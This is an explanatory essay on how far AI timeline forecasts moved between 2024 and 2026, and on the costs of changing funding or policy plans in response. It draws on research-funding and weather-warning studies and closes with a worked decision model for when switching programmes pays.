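# Acting on AI timeline forecasts: the costs of changing course and when hedging helps

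## What do AI timeline forecasts say, and how far have they moved?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability or impact. Planners mostly care about transformative AI, meaning AI able to change civilisation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, though forecasters use different thresholds for it. AI researchers, company executives, forecasting websites and independent writers all publish timelines. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders then come under pressure to change their spending, staffing and policies to match the latest one.

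Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, some of the best-known AI timeline forecasts moved later by a year or more and then earlier again, which makes them harder to act on.

### How to read a timeline

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from early 2026, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about catastrophic risk, discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long expected powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo estimated when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then because he spread much of the probability over many later years. His median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

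A headline could give any of these numbers as Kokotajlo's timeline. Ord thinks the median is often a better number to give than the peak, but that here it hides the spread, because almost everyone would hear "four years" as "between three and five", when Kokotajlo meant that it could be next year or six presidential terms away.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the term that ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the AI has not arrived by January 2029, Kokotajlo's median will slip by some three years even if he hasn't changed his mind about anything. Half of the remaining 72 points is 36, and adding that to the first 28 gives 64, which is about the cumulative total for January 2033. Only new evidence or a change in the forecaster's reasoning can move a median earlier.

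### Milestones, and disagreements that come from mixing them up

Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that tracks several milestones. An Automated Coder has arrived when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived, roughly, when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep a team of the world's best human researchers without AI help. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the level in Ord's example, could automate all white-collar work. The gap between the last two might be short because an AI that can do AI research can build better AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

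Other forecasts use different thresholds. Ord's is AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forecast "powerful AI" for late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines that definition and explains why its author doubts the date.

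When you compare such dates without their milestones, people seem to disagree more than they do. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. These dates are thirteen years apart, but they refer to different milestones. Both also estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. That is still a real disagreement, but both think the chance is large enough that somebody needs a plan.

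The wording of a question can distort forecasts even more than the choice of milestone. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for automating all tasks and 2116 for automating all occupations. It attributes the gap of about seventy years to definitions. That explanation seems too generous to the respondents, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and anyone with a settled view should give fairly similar answers to both questions. The gap suggests that many of them had no settled view.

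### From *AI 2027* to the summer of 2026

In the early 2020s, forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive mostly got shorter. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for human-level AI) fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period, according to figures that Ord reproduces.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took the title for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

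By then, the sudden jump in progress that some people had hoped for or dreaded had not come. Progress is usually measured by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human needs. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Instead, he saw them double about every 135 days that year, faster than the roughly 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, but without any very large jump. Around the turn of the year, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

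Forecasts then began to move earlier. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, guessed that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by December. By 5 March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored around 12 hours, though that measurement was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 2 April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

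The forecasters attributed their revisions partly to data. METR had improved its test suite, new models had kept up the fast trend, and the forecasters now thought horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, where they had previously assumed 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his target. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to handle three-year tasks, and he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Dividing the target by three saves about 1.6 doublings, or about six months on a plain exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, so roughly a third of his revision came from lowering the target.

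The next update, on 16 August, changed the medians less and laid out the uncertainty more fully. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
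| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three share an office, so to speak, and a model, and their early dates almost coincide. Their late dates are forty years apart.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest revision came on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had let METR's staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, work with its internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interview around fifteen employees. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times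 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

This is based on growth in AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that pools many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to messier work.

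Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. It helps that METR disclosed the redactions and took no payment from Anthropic, but the public evidence for a doubling is weaker than the private evidence METR describes.

Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling in the pace of AI progress matters for timelines. Progress in AI comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs keep growing at the old rate while overall progress doubles, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast (exactly 3 if the two sources used to contribute equally). Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model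 where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates about 10 times. That figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If AI already multiplies research labour by ten, and better AI multiplies it further, the process could compound quickly.

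On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling gives about the same answer, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.) In August their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the boldest. All of them now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland must have moved further, by at least two years in twelve weeks, because his August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

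The authors published the new dates in a hurry and warned of possible errors. Their different methods of extrapolation gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and the clustering is somewhat reassuring. But several of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they drew on data from separate companies. The authors listed possible reasons why the old model missed but reached no strong conclusion.

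Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also thinks much of the movement in forecasts was overdue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before METR's report. On that view, the forecasts jumped in November because forecasters had been slow to respond to more gradual changes in the world.

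Nikola Jurkovic, now a contributor to METR's research, has moved his forecast later and then back again. In December 2024, his *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024) gave a median of the end of 2027 for AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish and AI gains had changed the real world less than he expected. Seven weeks later the AI Futures Project shortened its own forecasts. In November, citing METR's report, Jurkovic returned to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gave new advice about what to work on based on that date. The time remaining until his median date went from three years to almost four and then to thirteen months.

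### Who was wrong, and in which direction

Forecasters should revise their forecasts as evidence comes in, so revisions alone don't show whether the forecasts were accurate. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months, including his own, with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concluded that superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

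Some of the misses were very large. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd gives two main reasons for his early errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends, but the new one held. He had also not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from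 10% to 20%.

Todd's score doesn't establish a general rule, though. Many of these errors probably share one cause, a trend that continued, so there were fewer independent failures than there appear to be. Todd also mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, which are some way from transformative AI. Todd and most others were cautious about the wider economy, and correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster could have expected much slower progress on FrontierMath and still be about right on when AI will transform the economy, but it's harder to be confident of that than it was.

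### The spread at the end of 2026

Newer evidence points the same way. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Yet the published medians for very powerful AI still run from 2027 to 2040:

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
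|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Jurkovic, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 | Jurkovic |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Mowshowitz |
| Ord, early 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | Forethought |
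| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |

Ord's figure is older than METR's report, so it may have changed since. The forecasts by Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project don't account for the possibility that companies or governments deliberately slow down, which would make the forecasts later. Patel's change of mind is bigger than it looks because his earlier median of 2032 was for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human does, a lower bar than superintelligence. Erdil has also changed his forecast from his earlier median of 2045 for automating remote work.

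Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about what happens if computing power and data stay roughly fixed while AI gets better at using them to improve AI. The feedback loop could continue through many orders of magnitude or stop early. Erdil thinks the evidence so far does not justify much confidence that it would continue, and puts the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists another question among the four biggest, which is how much the gap between clean, checkable tasks and messy real ones matters. METR's report is relevant to both questions but settles neither, since it measured the speed-up over one year, at one company, mostly on clean tasks.

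Someone who has to set a budget or draft a law now can respond to these shifting forecasts in several ways. They can follow the forecast, moving money, staff or policy to whatever looks best under the latest one. They can hedge, putting some resources where they will be useful if the main expectation proves wrong. They can look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably across many plausible futures even if it is best in none of them. Or they can write an adaptive plan, which sets out in advance which observations will change it and how. Following the forecast is the simplest option, and how well it works depends first on how much is lost with each change of course.

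## What does it cost to change course when a forecast moves?

When an organisation changes its plans, it loses something even if the new plan is better. That loss is the switching cost, and it leaves out any difference in merit between the two plans. It helps to split it into four, because some parts are much easier to recover than others:

- The one-off cost of the move, meaning the time and money people spend learning the new work, hiring for it and winding up the old work.
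- Options that close for good. If a team breaks up and its members take other jobs, the organisation can't return to the old plan when the forecast moves back.
- Time that money can't buy back. Some work has to happen in a fixed order and pays off only at the end, so someone who stops halfway has little to show for it, and someone who starts late can't catch up by spending more.
- Credibility. People who acted on a warning that came to nothing may ignore the next one.

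Repeated switching, or churn, incurs the one-off cost every time and gives the other losses more chances to occur. Most of the good evidence comes from science funding and weather forecasting, so applying it to AI takes some judgement.

### What it takes to move a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also publishes requests for applications, which offer money for work on a topic it has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. Myers measured how similar each request was to a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied.

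Scientists mostly applied for funding when the topic was already close to their own. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted more applicants, but its effect was much smaller than that of similarity.

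An earlier draft of Myers's paper estimated that a funder must offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference. This implies a starting amount of about a third of a million dollars a year. The estimate comes from the draft's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's 2018 blog post *The elasticity of science*. The published abstract omits the dollar figure but still concludes that switching costs are large.

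That million dollars is what a funder has to offer before a scientist will apply, not the value of the research lost by switching. Some of it covers learning and new equipment, which is a switching cost in the strict sense, and some of it pays for research that the scientist then does. Some may reflect scientists' preference for their own topics, or their wanting a bigger prize before they enter a competition they will probably lose. The estimate also comes from medical research, where a change of topic can mean new animals, instruments and collaborators. A machine-learning researcher could probably move from one safety problem to another for less.

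Myers also estimated what the grants produced and concluded that targeted research may more than make up for its extra cost, because it attracts more productive scientists. The 2018 draft was a little less favourable, with costs and benefits about even. That would benefit the funder, but the benefit to science as a whole is less clear, since those scientists would presumably have done good work on whatever they left. The gain also depends on the topic still mattering when they finish, and an agency that switched topics every year would have to pay the extra cost every year.

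Other studies look at how well people do after they change course. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved from their existing work in millions of papers and patents. The further they moved, the more the impact of their new work fell, and the decline was steep. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but wanted more on the benefits of pivoting, and suggested other explanations for the decline, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

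Doing poorly may also cause people to change course. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in roughly the first twelve years of their careers, and more later. One possible reason is that some young scientists switch because they are making no progress. Any study of people who chose to switch has trouble separating the harm done by switching from the problems that led to it.

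With that caveat, the cost looks fairly small at the start of a career. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed all 171,347 PhD applications to a large US public university between 2013 and 2023, 38.5% of which were to a different field from the applicant's last degree. After controlling for grades, test scores and other factors, they found that the average change of field was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, against a baseline of 15%. This is about the same as the effect of a 0.06 drop in undergraduate grade point average. Students who got in after changing field had a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time, which probably means a delay of some months on a five-year degree. They published about as much as other students and drew about as many citations, so there was no sign of a compensating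 benefit. A letter of recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though that result wasn't statistically significant on the main measure.

The cheapest way for a funder to follow a new forecast is therefore to recruit newcomers for the new work and leave established people where they are. But newcomers have the least protection if the funder changes its mind again.

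### What a surge and a squeeze did to young researchers

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government roughly doubled the NIH budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then froze it, so inflation reduced its value. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the effects on laboratories and young scientists in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* Politics drove both budget decisions, but something similar could happen to AI safety research if funders rushed in when timelines shortened and lost interest when they lengthened.

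One NIH researcher described the squeeze as "a completely new category of nightmare", yet in 2007 the budget was still about 48% larger than in 1998, after adjusting for the rising cost of research. It had grown by 66% during the doubling, then fallen 10.9% from its 2004 level by 2007 (1.66 × 0.89 = 1.48). *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter essay by the same two economists in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the fall as largely undoing the increase, which doesn't fit their own figures. Apparently, a research system can be in crisis with far more money than it had before a surge, because people have made commitments on the assumption that growth will continue.

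Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a standard investment model, in which the number of working scientists each year is last year's number, minus those who leave, plus newcomers. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year. It needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If funders want 1,500 scientists within five years, the field has to take on 150 newcomers in the first year, rising to 170 in the fifth. Once it reaches 1,500, it needs only 75 a year. Openings fall by more than half in a single year, even though the plan worked and nobody made cuts. Meanwhile, the students whom the boom attracted are still finishing their training.

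Something similar happened in medical research when the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) doubled and then stopped growing. During the doubling, the number of postdocs (junior scientists on temporary contracts in someone else's laboratory) rose quickly, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. After the growth stopped, applications from previously funded scientists rose from 16,325 in 2003 to 19,822 in 2006, and their success rate fell from 35% to 24%. For people who had never had an NIH grant, it fell from 20.5% to 14.7%. The share of successful first-time applicants who won with their original proposal fell from 49% in 2003 to 28% in 2007, and having to resubmit can delay a project by perhaps a year. NIH also cut the number of principal investigators among its own staff by 9%.

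The doubling didn't cause all of young scientists' problems. About three quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but the imbalance between postdocs and permanent posts had been growing since the early 1980s. Still, Freeman and Van Reenen think that a gradual increase would have done more good with the same money. Their argument relies on adjustment costs rising faster than the speed of change, so that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. Under the usual quadratic formula, which squares each year's change, a change of 10 units costs 100 if made in one year but only 20 if made in five yearly steps of 2 (5 × 2² = 20).

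However, they assume this shape. The studies they cite show only that adjustment costs are substantial for research compared with other kinds of investment. They also could not show that the surge wasted money. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories grew steadily after 1999 without speeding up, but nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling. They accept, too, that a sharp increase is sometimes better than a gradual one. A credible forecast of transformative AI within two years would be an obvious case, because it would leave no time for five small steps.

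### Options that close for good

The best evidence that some of these losses are permanent comes from late grant renewals, where the funder never changed its mind. NIH's standard grant for a scientist's own laboratory, the R01, lasts several years and can be renewed, but the renewal is sometimes delayed. *Science, Interrupted* shows that in the two years around such a delay, laboratories cut their spending by over 20% in an average month and by over 90% at the lowest point, mostly by paying employees less or not at all. Laboratories with other grants cut less.

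*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) follows people who worked in such laboratories, including graduate students, postdocs and laboratory managers, and considers only grants that NIH eventually renewed. Some of these people did not come back after the funding resumed. Most of the effect came from staff who left the United States permanently and published less afterwards. Five years later, funding delays accounted for about 5% of the people in the sample who weren't working in the country.

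Five per cent is a modest effect, and most staff stayed through the gap. But these were administrative delays. A funder that deliberately shut a programme and reopened it a year later would presumably lose more people, because it would have given them a clear reason to leave. A similar reversal is plausible in AI. A funder that closed its short-term programmes in December 2025 because progress had been slower that year would have wanted the same people back by April, when the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts.

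Instead of closing a programme when its forecast changes, an organisation can keep a smaller version running. That costs money, but it preserves the ability to expand again once more is known. The value of that ability is called option value, and it is highest when forecasts are changing a lot and the people would be hard to replace. Sometimes the new plan itself can't be reversed. A company that publishes a model's weights because it thinks dangerous AI is far away can't take them back when its forecast shortens.

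### Work that can't skip steps

In the Forethought essay, Ord lists kinds of work that can have large benefits, but only after several years. They include founding a research field, starting an organisation, building a movement, completing a PhD, writing a book and making a major career change. He estimates that a book takes about five years, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait another year or more for it to influence anyone. Money can shorten some of these steps, and AI can now shorten others, but neither much reduces the time readers take to change their minds.

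Interrupting some of these projects does so much damage because their growth compounds. The members of a movement recruit the next members, and the first people in a field train the next ones. Ord's examples are Giving What We Can and AI governance. He started Giving What We Can with the philosopher Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and it now has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

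Suppose an organisation's output grows by 25% a year for this reason. If it produces 1 unit in its first year, it produces about 7.5 in its tenth and about 33 over the decade. If the founder instead stops after four years because a forecast has changed, and starts a new project that also begins at 1 unit and grows by 25% a year, the total for the decade is about 17. That is about half as much output for the same ten years of effort, before counting anything lost in the move itself.

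Such projects will have produced very little if transformative AI overtakes them in year five, because more than half of the 33 units come in the last three years. Ord thinks this risk is easy to overrate. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, which lowers the expected value of a book by only a fifth. Someone who accepted the AI Futures Project's November dates would lower it far more. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on catastrophic risk, because he thought AI might come too soon for it to matter, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done. That is only one case, and no one can yet report that their book came out too late, because transformative AI hasn't arrived.

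How much you lose by abandoning a project also depends on when you stop. Dropping a five-year project after six months loses six months of work, but dropping it six months before the end gives up the whole benefit to save six months. Finishing at that point isn't the sunk cost fallacy, because the reason to finish is how little work remains, not how many years have been spent. So a PhD student with six months left should probably finish even if the forecast is fairly alarming, though the same forecast might be a good reason for someone else not to enrol.

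Someone who changes plans whenever one forecaster does can end up starting projects and never finishing them. For example, a person who decided that the median Jurkovic gave in February 2026 left time for a four-year project would have been nine months in when he shortened it again. By then they would have put in most of what it takes to start, without getting any of the results.

### Do false alarms cost credibility?

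When a forecaster warns of something that doesn't happen, people may discount the next warning, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Researchers have studied it most closely for tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service issues many warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 did more harm in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other factors held constant. This is the strongest evidence for the effect because it counts casualties and doesn't rely on what people say they would do. But places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways the analysis didn't account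 for.

An experiment can avoid that problem. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer gave advice, and some groups got more false alarms than others. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

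*Cry Wolf Effect?*, a later study by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and compared their answers with the warning records of their counties. The actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people took shelter. Residents didn't seem to know what that share was, and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. It's hard to see how people could lose trust in a forecaster over a record they don't know about, though they might still react to their own experience of false alarms without knowing the overall rate. The studies suggest that false alarms probably do some damage, but that a few more or fewer matter less than forecasters tend to fear.

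### When a named year passes quietly

In early 2026, Forethought published Ord's warning that if forecasters name a single year and it passes without incident, the public may write off both the forecasters and the wider community they belong to. He expected some of this in 2027, because so many people had heard of *AI 2027* and many media outlets had reported it as a sharp prediction. He says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining. If AI takes longer, the people who worry about its risks could lose much of their influence before it arrives.

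In mid-2025 the writer Valentine proposed, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, that if 2028 came and the situation felt basically the same, people on LessWrong, a major forum for discussing AI risk, should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine called this a kind of collective stop-loss order, after the instruction investors give to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. Valentine argued that frightening people into action makes sense in a burning house but leaves everyone exhausted if the danger takes decades, and suggested, more speculatively, that some of the fear is an outlet for old emotional pain. Valentine also noted that a failed prediction would be hard to judge, since its supporters could say that publishing it had changed what happened.

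Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was a terrible test. Most of the people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the likeliest period, so they expected a quiet 2028. He was right about the logic, and how much a quiet year matters depends on the forecast. Suppose that a listener trusts two forecasters equally. One gives transformative AI a 27% chance of arriving by some year, as Kokotajlo did for 2028 in early 2026, and a sceptic gives it 5%. If the year passes without it, the listener's trust should shift only from 50:50 to about 43:57, because the forecasters gave that outcome probabilities of 73% and 95%. If the first forecaster had said 60%, it should shift to about 30:70. The forecasts of November 2026, which have a Superhuman AI Researcher probably arriving in 2027, are much closer to the second case. A quiet year would count against them more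 than it did against *AI 2027*, unless a deliberate slowdown explains it.

The tornado studies apply only partly to AI forecasts. Tornado warnings come often and from one official source, so in principle people can learn how reliable they are, and responding to one takes less than an hour in the basement. A dated AI warning comes from a handful of people, happens once or twice, and may lead a government to spend billions or a student to change careers. People who have given up that much are likely to react more strongly to a false alarm. A minister who has used political capital to act on one date will also be harder to persuade about the next. But 2027 is unlikely to be as quiet as a county after a false tornado alarm. Valentine's condition was that things feel much as they did in 2025, and AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. People may well forgive the forecasters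 if they decide that only the year was wrong and not the direction.

LeClerc and Joslyn's result about probabilities is the most useful one here, but in their experiment the probability was part of the forecast that people acted on. A probability in a footnote to a dramatic title probably has much less effect, as the reception of *AI 2027* suggests.

### The cost of staying put

All of these costs are reasons not to change course. But if the new forecast was right, staying put also causes losses, and they are harder to see. Scientists complained in *Science* and *Cell* after the NIH squeeze, but a safety technique that was never developed because the funder was still planning for 2045 draws no such complaints.

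People also stay on course without deciding to. The scientists Myers studied stayed close to their old topics even when the money was good, and Xiang and colleagues cite other evidence that scientists avoid large moves even for substantial grants. So individual researchers will probably move too little when a forecast changes for good reasons. Funders can redirect a budget in one board meeting, so they are at greater risk of moving too often.

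Waiting also makes the eventual move more expensive. Under the quadratic formula that made the NIH surge look wasteful, an organisation that needs to change by 10 units within five years pays 20 if it starts now and changes by 2 units a year. If it waits three years for better information, it has to change by 5 units a year and pays 50. If it waits until the final year, it pays 100. Whether the information is worth the extra 30 or 80 depends on how likely it is to change the decision. Ord doubts that waiting will bring much decisive information, because the uncertainty about timelines is unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will remain. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient forecast to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

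Simmons and Sutter found a similar balance for tornadoes. False alarms and short notice affected casualties about equally, so the weather service couldn't have reduced deaths by issuing fewer warnings and catching fewer tornadoes, or by issuing more and catching more.

Work whose steps must happen in order has a last useful starting date, after which extra money can't get it finished in time. Suppose a government needs three years to draft a law, pass it and staff a regulator, and that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2029. The government has to begin by the end of 2026, when its advisers still can't tell which forecaster is right.

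## How large must a forecast change be before changing plans pays?

A forecast change justifies a new plan only if the new plan is better than the old one by more than the cost of switching. That depends on how much the two plans differ in value and how far the forecast is likely to move again. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

### Two programmes and a switching cost

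Suppose an organisation can run one of two programmes. One, such as improving security at today's AI companies, helps mainly if transformative AI comes early. The other, such as training new researchers, helps mainly if it comes late. For simplicity, suppose also that AI arrives either within about five years or after about ten.

| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Early-arrival programme | 100 | 20 |
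| Late-arrival programme | 10 | 90 |

Let *p* be the probability of early arrival. The early programme is worth 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 80*p*, and the late one is worth 90 − 80*p*. The two are equal when 160*p* = 70, so the break-even probability is about 0.44. It is below one half because the wrong choice loses 90 points if AI comes early and only 70 if it comes late.

Now suppose switching programmes loses 16 points. The early programme's advantage is 160*p* − 70, so switching to it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.54. Switching to the late programme is worthwhile only when *p* is below 0.34. Between 0.34 and 0.54, the inaction band, the best response is to keep the current plan, whichever it is. Two organisations that both put the chance of early arrival at 0.45 can therefore be right to run different programmes if they started with different ones.

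Here, each percentage point the forecast moves past break-even adds 1.6 points to the value of switching, so a switch that costs 16 points needs a forecast ten percentage points past break-even. If switching cost 8 points, five percentage points would be enough. If it cost more than 70, an organisation on the early programme should never switch, however distant AI came to seem.

Suppose the organisation starts on the late programme and its forecast of early arrival goes back and forth:

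| Forecast | Following every crossing of 0.44 | Using the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Stays on late | Stays on late |
| 0.48 | Switches to early | Stays on late |
| 0.40 | Switches to late | Stays on late |
| 0.48 | Switches to early | Stays on late |
| 0.40 | Switches to late | Stays on late |
| 0.60 | Switches to early | Switches to early |
| Total cost | 80 | 16 |

If the payoff depends on which programme is running when AI arrives, both organisations end up with the early one, which is worth 68 at a forecast of 0.60. After switching costs, the organisation that used the band has 52 and the one that followed every crossing has −12. An organisation that ignored forecasts and stayed on the late programme would have 42, which is better than following every crossing but worse than using the band. Ignoring forecasts would have been a bigger mistake at a forecast of 0.70, where staying on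 the late programme gives up 42 points to save 16.

The band also applies after the switch. After moving at 0.60, the organisation should stay on the early programme if the forecast drops back to 0.48, or even to 0.40, and switch back only if it falls below 0.34.

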